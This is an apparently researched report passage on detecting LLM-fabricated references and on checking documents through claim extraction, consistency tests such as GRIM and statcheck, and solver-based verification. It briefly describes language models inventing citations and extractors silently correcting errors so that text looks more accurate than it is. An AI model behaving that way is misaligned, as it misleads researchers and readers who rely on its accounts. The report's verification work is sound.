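Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers released before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for each reference's title and matched 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, corrected badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. They found some of those on Google Scholar.

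Even before people wrote with language models, formatting errors and gaps in the databases left some cited titles unmatched. The unmatched share held fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues took the earlier level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess as fabricated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for 2025.

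This method can estimate the rate of fabrication without showing that any particular reference is fabricated. Suppose 1% of references went unmatched before language models and 1.4% do now. Of 100,000 new references, 1,400 will be unmatched, but about 1,000 of those would have been unmatched anyway. The other 400 or so are probably fabricated, but the data don't show which ones they are. Anyone who picked an unmatched reference at random and accused its author of fabrication would be wrong about 71% of the time. Epidemiologists similarly estimate the deaths caused by a heatwave from the number above normal, without knowing which people would have survived in cooler weather.

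The estimate assumes that the ordinary error rate stayed the same. If authors started citing more unindexed works after 2022, the method would count the increase as fabrications. Zhao and colleagues found that the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where more of the writing showed signs of AI use (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with such signs. That makes language models the likely main cause, though other changes may have contributed. The method can also undercount, because it misses any fabricated reference that uses a real title.

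The rates also suggest that the 2% in Kim and colleagues' calculation is high for most published work. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, fewer than 4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked references one by one for fabrication in an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. HealthDay reports that they started with 125.6 million references in about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to each record in a biomedical database. According to Badalova and Mayr, a reference counted as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title appeared in none of the major databases. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. HealthDay reports that one paper in 2,828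 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Requiring two signs of fabrication protects authors from false accusations but misses many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the 23% of references that the Lancet audit excluded because they had no identifier, as references to nonexistent works often don't. The audit's validation estimated precision but not the detection rate, as Practical Neurology noted, so its count can't be scaled up to a total. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at the medical evidence organization Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the team had given too little detail about its methods.

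A follow-up by the same team covered 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing and classified 1,135 references as fabricated, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Two experts reviewed 400 of them and confirmed 85.8%, which gives a better idea of how far to trust such classifications. That rate is far better than the tools in the table above would achieve, but it implies that about 160 of the 1,135 would not be confirmed as fabrications. Neither audit shows who or what made up a given reference. It could be a language model or a company that sells fake papers.

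Fabricated works are also getting into the databases. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles on Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear there because papers cite them. The last step of their check accepted a title if there was consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. A fabricated reference that enough authors copy could therefore pass this check and others like it.

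### Screening by conferences and arXiv

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, screened its 2026 submissions with a program that extracted their references and searched for them in several databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) acknowledges that the program had a "significant false positive rate". For instance, it flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, therefore looked at every flagged reference, and the program chairs then checked them all again. At least three people examined each flagged paper. The conference rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without further review and allowed authors to appeal.

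That is a lot of work for a conference with 19,525 submissions. Ali and Elawady report that, in a separate check, GPTZero flagged 9,000 of about 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions for manual review.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) ran its check later, on the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) had found nonexistent references in about 300 papers from ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025. According to ACL's statement, an automated system flagged possible problems, and senior members of the program committee confirmed that the references did not exist. The chairs then rejected more than 100 papers, though some authors may already have booked their travel. Those papers had to go back through the normal submission process.

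arXiv penalizes the author as well as the paper. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submitting work with "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include fabricated references and leftover remarks by the model, such as an offer to make changes. Dietterich wrote that banned authors would afterwards have to get papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which that condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three papers.

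arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. Sigurðsson did not give its error rates. Before the announcement, most fabricated references were getting through. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of those in submissions passed arXiv's moderation, which was not designed to check reference lists. Journals caught an even smaller share. Of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% were still there in the published version.

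## Dividing a document into claims that can be checked

The memo's account of earlier research cites a study for the sentence "It doubled homework completion, and the gain lasted two years". A reference checker would pass the citation because the study exists. But the researchers followed the pupils for only two months, so if they found that completion doubled, the first half of the sentence is right and the second half has no support.

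A checker must work out what a sentence states before checking it. *Claim extraction* turns a document into a list of separate claims that a program can check one at a time. An extractor gives no verdict on the claims, but if it leaves one out, nobody checks that claim, and if it garbles one, the verdict applies to something the author never wrote.

### What counts as a claim

A claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. "The trial enrolled 240 pupils" is a claim even if the number is wrong. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) adds that a claim should be specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for.

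Their examples of sentences without a claim include an opinion ("Technological progress should be inclusive") and advice ("Try to show appreciation to your friends"). They also exclude speculation about the future. No evidence available today can settle a prediction that enrolment will reach 300 by June, though it may become checkable in June. But if the memo says the education ministry predicts 300, that is a claim about the ministry, and a checker can look it up.

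Definitions are harder to classify. "We use 'attainment' to mean the score on the spring test" tells readers how the memo uses a word, so there is nothing to verify. "Most researchers define attainment by test scores" is a claim about researchers that can be checked. Some extractors don't make this distinction. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when language models should use tools, uses an extraction prompt that lists "definition" as a type of claim and favors extracting too many claims over too few.

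Many sentences mix checkable claims with opinions. "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership" contains one claim, that John is the CEO, and one opinion. People often disagree about what counts as a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which of 6,490 sentences in AI-written answers contained a claim. The annotators' agreement was 0.44 in their first practice round, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements.

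### Half-right sentences and FActScore

Sentences like the memo's are common. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used a language model to split about 10,000 sentences from more recent summaries and got roughly five claims per sentence.

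Researchers used to deal with half-right sentences in one of two ways. Some added a "partly supported" label, which different people applied differently. Others failed any sentence that contained an error, which gave the same zero to a sentence with one mistake and a sentence with five. Min and colleagues instead split each text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that convey one piece of information each, and scored the text with a simple formula:

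FActScore = atomic facts that the source supports / all atomic facts in the text

The memo's sentence would score 1/2. A model's score is the average over the texts it writes, excluding requests it declines. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies and had people check the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

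The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, but a research memo doesn't, because an error in its main result matters more than an error in the name of a school. The formula also measures only precision, so a system can raise its score by writing less or by adding trivial facts.

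*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes the methods that followed. SAFE (2024) rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, and sets a target number of facts so that very short answers score lower. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps the dates and places that qualify them. Some later work, such as *OpenFActScore* (2025), still uses the original formula.

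### How Claimify extracts claims

Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, takes a question and an AI-written answer. It uses a language model in three stages to work through the answer one sentence at a time, with neighbouring sentences as context.

In Claimify's first stage, selection, the model keeps a sentence, drops it or cuts it down to what someone could verify. Given a sentence about an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it kept the number and removed "mind blowing". Claimify runs this stage three times, and the sentence goes on only if the model finds something to check in at least two runs.

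The next stage checks for ambiguity, again with two votes out of three. Sometimes a word has no clear referent, as in "They will update the policy next year". Sometimes the grammar allows two readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. The model judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. They probably would if the context shows that Company A makes solar panels and Company B saves water on farms. If both are described only as "environmental pioneers", readers wouldn't agree, and Claimify extracts no claims from the sentence, even from any part that was clear.

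Other researchers have adopted similar rules for declining ambiguous statements. The prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), for example, forbids extracting a claim from an ambiguous statement unless the text resolves the ambiguity. Such rules give vague writing less scrutiny than clear writing, so a checker should show the reader which sentences the extractor declined.

In the last stage, the model splits the sentence into self-contained claims. It puts brackets around words it inferred from the context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reviewer can see which words to trust less.

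Because the extractor is a language model, it may also correct an error without flagging the change. If a summary dates the first Moon landing to 1968 and the extractor writes 1969, the checker will pass a claim that the summary never made. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, warns that such changes make a text look more accurate than it is. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore uses an extraction prompt that requires the model to copy claims exactly, however implausible. But copying too strictly would leave unclear what "It" refers to in the memo's sentence.

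### Three criteria for a good extractor

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extractors by three criteria. *Entailment* means if the text is true, every extracted claim must be true. *Coverage* means the claims include everything verifiable in the text and leave out the rest. *Decontextualization* means each claim carries enough context to be checked on its own.

An extracted claim has enough context if adding more would not change the verdict. Suppose a text reports that John Smith supported government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor writes only "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that he opposes regulating healthcare and flag the claim, although the original sentence was right. To measure such failures, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched the web for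 evidence on both versions and compared the results.

A short claim can also pass for the wrong reason. An extractor might take "Miller has been described as an architect" from a sentence calling Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. The checker could then find a John Miller who designs buildings and report the claim as supported. Metropolitansky and Larson count that as a failure too.

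They compared Claimify with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD, a method that splits sentences and adds context in one step. The test used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, and all four methods ran on the same GPT-4o model. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Extractor | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
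| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 | 78.4 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 | 78.2 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 | 78.3 |

Claimify's main advantage is coverage. DnD and SAFE extracted something from nearly every sentence, including opinions, while VeriScore missed almost half of the verifiable details. Missed details are the more serious problem for someone checking a report, because any errors in them go unchecked, whereas an extracted opinion only wastes a little time. Even Claimify missed about one detail in eight. It was only slightly better than the others at preserving context, and about a fifth of its claims still lacked context that affected the verdict or the evidence behind it. The comparison may also favour Claimify, since the same two researchers designed both the extractor and the evaluation criteria.

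### Splitting the memo's sentence

Suppose the sentence before the memo's claim reads "An earlier study gave pupils an AI tutor for mathematics". "It" then means the tutor in that study, and a careful extractor would write two claims:

1. [The AI mathematics tutor in the earlier study] doubled homework completion.
2. [The increase in homework completion in the earlier study] lasted two years.

Both claims keep the original citation. The checker can now pass the first and flag the duration alone.

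A poor extractor might produce the claim "The AI tutor doubled homework completion". In this memo, "the AI tutor" would normally mean the one in the agent's own trial, so the checker might search the trial's data files and wrongly flag a correct statement. "The gain lasted two years" is worse because it doesn't say what was gained. If another study found that test scores stayed higher for two years, the checker could accept that as support.

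If the previous sentence had mentioned both a tutor and a homework club, "It" could mean either. Claimify would probably skip the sentence, so the false duration would never reach the checker.

### Conditionals, comparisons, causes and hedges

The memo's sentence is easy to split because "and" joins two statements that can be true or false separately. Other sentences lose their meaning when an extractor splits them. These examples are invented.

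| Sentence | Careless extraction | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "If pupils use the tutor daily, their marks rise." | "Pupils use the tutor daily." "Their marks rise." | The sentence states neither of these |
| "Reading scores rose more than maths scores." | "Reading scores rose." "Maths scores rose." | Both could be true if maths scores rose more |
| "Absences fell because the tutor sent reminders." | "Absences fell." "The tutor sent reminders." | Both could be true if a flu outbreak had simply ended |
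| "The tutor may help weaker readers." | "The tutor helps weaker readers." | The claim is stronger than the original |

An extractor has to keep the conditional whole. It can split the causal sentence if it adds a third claim that the reminders caused the fall. From the comparison, it has to extract at least a claim about which score rose more.

The extractor should keep "may" in the hedged sentence. Claimify might drop the sentence, as it did with one that said a treatment "could revolutionize transplantation". Dropping speculation about the future makes sense, but in a research memo "may" often means that the evidence is weak, and a checker could compare that with the evidence. Dropping every hedged sentence would leave many of a cautious author's findings unchecked.

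One remedy is to identify the relations in a sentence before splitting it. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), the extractor first lists any causes, comparisons, negations and attributions, then writes claims that preserve them.

Serious distortions may be fairly rare in ordinary text. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 extractions checked by hand. Five changed the meaning slightly, three did not fully split a passage, two left it unclear what a pronoun referred to, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the faulty extractions barely changed the scores. The results could be worse for a document full of conditions and causal arguments.

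### How small a claim should be

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim for each state, but an extractor could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". In practice, people and models often stop at the same point. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. Where they differed, ChatGPT usually produced more.

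Splitting a sentence into small claims makes it easier to find which part is wrong, but a claim can lose context it needs to be accurate. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, one of the extractors they tested, reduces claims to a subject, a relation and an object, so it produces "France has population of 64.5 million". A checker that finds a figure including the overseas departments might flag that claim as false. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, but then a wrong year makes the entire claim count as false.

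Their own method, TriQua, stores the population as a core fact and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The checker receives all three together but marks each one separately, so a wrong year gives a score of 2/3 instead of 0. On ChatGPT's biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 on a 0-to-1 scale when the researchers used their main model, while VeriScore's differed by 0.090. The improvement is small, and biographies suit the method because they consist mostly of facts about named people and places.

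The best claim size also depends on the model that does the checking. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) define a claim's *atomicity* as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0. One of their checkers was most confident at atomicity 1, with two facts per claim. They trained a small program to decide when to stop splitting for a given checker, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

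Magomere and colleagues compared this program, DyDecomp, with the splitting methods of FActScore and VeriScore and with their own trained extractor, DAD. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score out of 100, averaged here over supported and unsupported texts.

| Extractor | Average claims per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| DAD | 8.1 | 71.8 |
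| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |

The extractors that split a moderate amount did best, although DyDecomp used a different checking model, so its score is not strictly comparable. DyDecomp's results on a set of long Copilot answers show the danger of splitting too little. It had the highest F1 of any method, 67.6, and recognized 94% of the supported answers, but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Most unsupported answers mix true and false statements, and a search based on a large piece of text is less likely to find evidence against the false part.

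### Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate

Splitting a sentence into claims helps a reader locate an error, but it does not reliably improve the verdict on the whole sentence. Hu, Long and Wang noted in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) that splitting had improved results in some earlier studies and worsened them in others. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and made checking two to four times as expensive.

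Newer results still conflict. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting improved accuracy on all five of its benchmarks, by 0.2 percentage points where the claims were already simple and by 25.8 on a set of complex scientific claims. Liu and colleagues found that checking whole claims beat every splitting method overall. With their main model, checking whole claims gave an F1 of 86.2, against 85.9 for TriQua and 81.1 for RefChecker.

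The difference may come partly from the checking models. *CREDENCE* used a model with 8 billion parameters, while Liu and colleagues used one with 397 billion, and a small model probably benefits more from simpler questions. Liu and colleagues also supplied the evidence for every claim, so their test couldn't show whether smaller claims make evidence easier to find, which matters when a checker has to search for it.

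Some of the losses occur because errors on individual claims accumulate. Many checkers pass a sentence only if all of its claims pass. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, a sentence with five true claims passes with probability 0.95^5, or 77%, so the checker wrongly flags 23% of such sentences. Liu and colleagues observed this tendency in TriQua, which rejected more supported claims than the whole-claim check did.

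How a program splits claims also affects its accuracy. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had models sort each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and check the parts separately. This cut one model's accuracy on one benchmark from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the models could instead split each claim into as many facts as it contained, the largest drop in any test was 7.4 points, and several results improved.

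Each part of a claim also needs its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on rumours from breaking news. F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.56 for whole claims. It rose to 0.63 when the model received the parts, passages that people had picked out for each part, and the correct verdicts on the parts, which a real checker would have to produce itself. With a model's own verdicts, F1 was 0.60 if each part had its own passages, but 0.43 if the full set of evidence was repeated for every part. Splitting a report's sentences and pasting the same long source beside every claim could therefore be worse than not splitting them at all.

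A sentence can lack support even when there is evidence for each of its parts. Dey and Collomosse describe cases in which separate documents support the parts of a claim but describe different events. Checking the evidence again against the original claim recovered about half of the accuracy lost to their rigid splitting, but it doesn't reliably catch these cases. They therefore added a later step that scores every three-sentence stretch of the evidence against the full claim. This step can withdraw a verdict of support if no stretch backs the claim strongly enough or if one contradicts it. In the example about absences, a checker might find one page confirming that absences fell and another confirming that the tutor sent reminders. The later step would look for a passage saying that absences fell because of the reminders.

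## Whether the document agrees with itself

Once an extractor has divided the memo into claims, a checker can compare them with one another before opening any sources. A document is *internally consistent* if all its statements could be true at once. The memo is inconsistent because it gives a total of 240 pupils, but its 150 pupils with the tutor and 80 without add up to 230.

Checking a memo for internal consistency is the closest equivalent in prose to type checking a program. mypy can show from a program's text alone that `number + 1` can't work, and a consistency checker likewise needs only the memo. An inconsistency proves that something is wrong, but not which statement to correct. If a memo's total is ten more than the sum of its two groups of pupils, the total may be too high or one of the groups too low. The proof also depends on reading the memo correctly. If ten pupils had left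 before anyone assigned them to a group, all three figures could be right. A consistent document can also be false, since a leaflet that dated the 1969 Moon landing to 1968 on every page would pass.

A real type checker for English is possible if it accepts only a small part of the language. *Linguine* (Hu, 2025) presents a programming language made of simple English sentences, in which every "it" must refer to exactly one earlier item of the right type. Hu made three faulty versions of each of nine short programs: one with a pronoun that had nothing to refer to, one with a pronoun that had two possible meanings, and one with a type mismatch, such as adding text to a number. The compiler rejected all 27 faulty programs. But it accepts only sentences that fit about 150 grammar rules, so it couldn't read the memo.

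### Recomputing the figures

A program can check the memo's enrolment figures if it knows what each one counts and how they are related:

```
enrolled = 240, with_tutor = 150, without_tutor = 80
rule: enrolled = with_tutor + without_tutor
memo.md: error: 150 + 80 = 230, but enrolled = 240
```

It is easy to add the two groups but harder to know that they should make up the whole. A template can state that rule in advance. Without one, a language model has to infer the rule from the sentence and may get it wrong.

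A program can check percentages, units and dates the same way. If the memo reported that 78 of the 240 pupils, or 30%, had left, the program would calculate that 78 is 32.5% of 240. If the template records a unit for each figure, the program can reject a sum that mixes minutes and hours. It can also flag an eight-week trial dated 3 March to 30 May, which is over twelve weeks. It has to allow for rounding, because three equal groups, each rounded to 33%, add up to 99% even when the report is correct.

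Researchers ran such checks on each other's papers long before language models wrote any. GRIM, a test that Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose 25 pupils rate the tutor in whole numbers and the memo gives a mean of 3.47. The ratings would have to add up to 25 × 3.47 = 86.75, which is impossible for whole numbers. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44, and 87 gives 3.48, so no set of 25 ratings has a mean of 3.47. The error could be in the mean or in the number of pupils. If six pupils had skipped the question, 19 ratings adding up to 66 would give 3.47.

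The test gets weaker as groups get larger. With 25 ratings, only 25 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible means, so GRIM would catch about three-quarters of random errors. With 100 or more ratings, every two-decimal value is possible and the test catches nothing. So it couldn't check an average rating from the memo's 150 tutored pupils unless the memo gave more decimal places.

statcheck, a free program, recomputes p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant if it is below .05. It follows from two other numbers that papers report, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe how the program works:

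1. It converts the article to plain text.
2. It searches for results written in the American Psychological Association's format, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05".
3. It recomputes the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. It flags the result if the two p-values disagree, and marks the error as gross if the correct value would fall on the other side of .05.

In that example, a t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which looks like a gross error. But the authors may have rounded to 2.0 from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, and the p-values for that range run from .0498 to .0613. Since some of those values are below .05, statcheck passes the result.

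Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 psychology articles and found results it could read in 16,695 of them. About half of those had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross error. Gross errors were more common among results reported as significant, which could mean authors check less carefully for mistakes in their favour.

The researchers also compared statcheck with a check of 49 articles by hand. Statcheck read only 67.5% of the results, mostly because authors had put them in tables or inserted another number before the p-value. It flagged 56 of the 775 results it read. Eleven of those flags, about a fifth, were for p-values that authors had properly adjusted for multiple tests. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* lists two further causes of false alarms: one-tailed tests, which have smaller p-values, and misread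 characters, such as a comma used as a decimal point. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) rejects the tool's whole design.

Even so, statcheck seems to help when authors can respond to its flags. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that adopted statcheck and two similar journals that hadn't. Inconsistencies fell steeply where editors used the tool. Nuijten helped write statcheck. The journals also weren't assigned to use it at random, so part of the decline may have other causes.

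Recomputation can't show whether consistent numbers come from the right analysis. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that such checks don't show which run produced a number. The memo's effect of 0.31 would therefore pass if both it and its p-value came from the same wrong subgroup.

### Contradictions between distant passages

Many contradictions involve no arithmetic. A report might state that every school used the tutor all year and, forty pages later, that two schools stopped using it in March. A checker can use a language model, or a smaller model trained to recognize entailment and contradiction, to test whether both claims can be true.

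Comparing every pair of claims is difficult because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of claims. A document with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 claims make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 claims make 499,500. A model that wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs would raise about 50 false alarms in the shorter document and about 5,000 in the longer one.

Retrieval reduces the number of comparisons. A program converts each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares it only with the claims whose numbers are most similar. With ten neighbours per claim, 1,000 claims need at most 10,000 comparisons, or 2% of all possible pairs. However, the search can miss contradictions between claims that don't look alike. For example, "Every pupil sat the spring test" and "72 families had withdrawn by February" share almost no words, and it takes some thought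 to see that they conflict.

Checking statements in pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three statements are combined. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with email addresses. Suppose an address must contain exactly one "@", end with a full stop, and have no full stop after the "@". An address can meet any two of these requirements, but not all three.

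A language model can instead read all the statements together. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested this with 380 short sets of contradictory statements about where places lay on a fictional map. The models could either work out how two places were related or point out that the statements conflicted. GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, and newer ones may pass such a test easily. But the statements in each set were on one subject and next to each other, while two conflicting sentences in a report may be forty pages apart.

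*LegalWiz* (2025) comes closer to real documents. It generated long legal documents, planted contradictions in them and compared ways of finding them. Combining an entailment model with a language model gave the best balance between catching contradictions and avoiding false alarms, especially within a single document. Contradictions between documents were harder to detect because the context varied. For instance, two contracts might use "the tenant" for different people. The documents and contradictions were synthetic, so the results may not apply to contradictions that writers create by accident.

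### Translating rules into logic

A *solver* is a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. It can find a contradiction among any number of statements without comparing them in pairs. A language model now usually translates the statements into formulas first. Chen and colleagues had models translate each requirement into both a formula for a solver and a short Python program. The Python program can test whether a proposed email address meets the requirements, but only the solver can show that no address would. On some of their tests, these checkers more than doubled the models' scores for recognizing impossible sets of requirements.

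The best-documented commercial system is Automated Reasoning checks, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy and can also find conflicting rules within the policy. An, Bayless and colleagues work through an airline's refund policy in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

1. A language model reads the policy and defines variables, such as whether the flight operated, whether the passenger travelled and whether a refund is due.
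2. It writes the policy's rules in terms of these variables. One rule is that a passenger who didn't travel on a flight that operated gets no refund. Another is that a passenger who was denied boarding gets one.
3. It translates the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion. Here the premises are that the flight operated and the passenger was denied boarding and didn't travel. The conclusion is that a refund is due.
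4. The solver looks for a way to make the rules and the premises true together. There is none, because one rule grants the refund and the other refuses it. The verdict is "Impossible", with the two rules as the explanation.

The airline's policy was consistent, but it listed exceptions in a later passage, and the model had left them out of the first rule. Once someone adds the exceptions, the solver can test the conclusion. The result is "Valid" if the conclusion must be true whenever the rules and premises are true, "Invalid" if it must be false, and "Satisfiable" if it could be either. "Satisfiable" means that the answer depends on something it doesn't mention.

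That last verdict can reveal errors that are easy to miss. In another of An and colleagues' examples, a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, but a visitor who uses 15 of the credits the park sells at a discount pays only $35.34, even with a smaller senior discount. The solver found this case, but two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer.

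### How accurate the translated checks are

AWS's launch announcement from August 2025, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, states its main claim in its title, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. The closest figure in An and colleagues' evaluation is 99.4%, which measures soundness rather than accuracy. Soundness is their term for one minus the share of all answers that the system wrongly approves (here 10 of 1,689), so a system that approved nothing would score 100%.

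The system has three language models translate each answer separately, and by default it abstains unless all three translations agree. It approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, so its accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%. The table compares it with other methods on the same questions about policy documents. A positive verdict here means that an answer was certified as correct, so the last column gives precision, the share of certified answers that were in fact correct.

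| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% |
| LINC, an earlier system using logic | 6.6% | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's repeated answers | 86.3% | 21.1% | 89.2% |

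An approval from Amazon's system is only slightly better evidence than one from the LLM judge. An approval from Amazon's system multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 8 (14.9 / 1.8), compared with about 6 for Sonnet. The main difference is that Amazon's system approves far fewer answers, both correct and incorrect. That may suit a bank that can pass the rest to its staff, as An and colleagues intend. But someone using it to check a report would still have to read most of the correct sentences.

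People improved the results by spending several hours correcting the translation of the airline policy. The system then approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from two. People had used some of these answers while making the corrections, but about a third were new.

### When the translation is wrong

A solver's proof covers only what was translated into formulas. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The system may mark this as valid if the translated policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

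A correct verdict also doesn't show that the translation was right. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared 950 language-model translations of 197 problems with reference translations. In 260 cases the solver gave the same verdict for both, although they meant different things. For example, a model might write "less than" where the problem has "greater than", and the solver would report that each version can be satisfied. The 260 may include a few acceptable translations, because the researchers counted any difference in logical meaning from the reference as an error. Within this set, a checker given only the verdict could do no better than chance at telling good translations from bad.

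They therefore trained a language model to judge whether the problem and its translation matched. Given one good and one bad translation, the model scored the good one higher 96% of the time. That is a strong result, but confidence in the proof now rests partly on an LLM judge.

Another way to test a translation is to reverse it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model translate a legal rule into logic, turn the logic back into English, and translate that English into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. They tested 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The two versions agreed for 45% to 67% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When the models could diagnose and repair their mistakes, agreement rose to between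 79% and 86%.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a faithful translation. If the first step drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and so will the second translation. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate entailment model to compare the original rules with their English reconstructions. The meaning had drifted in about 16% of the rules that passed, compared with 29% of those that failed, though these rates are rough because the entailment model makes mistakes. Singh and colleagues got worse results from a round-trip check, which ranked good translations above bad ones only 58% of the time. Their test was harder in one respect, because the only bad translations it included were ones that already produced the right verdict.

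### Certificates attached to a model's output

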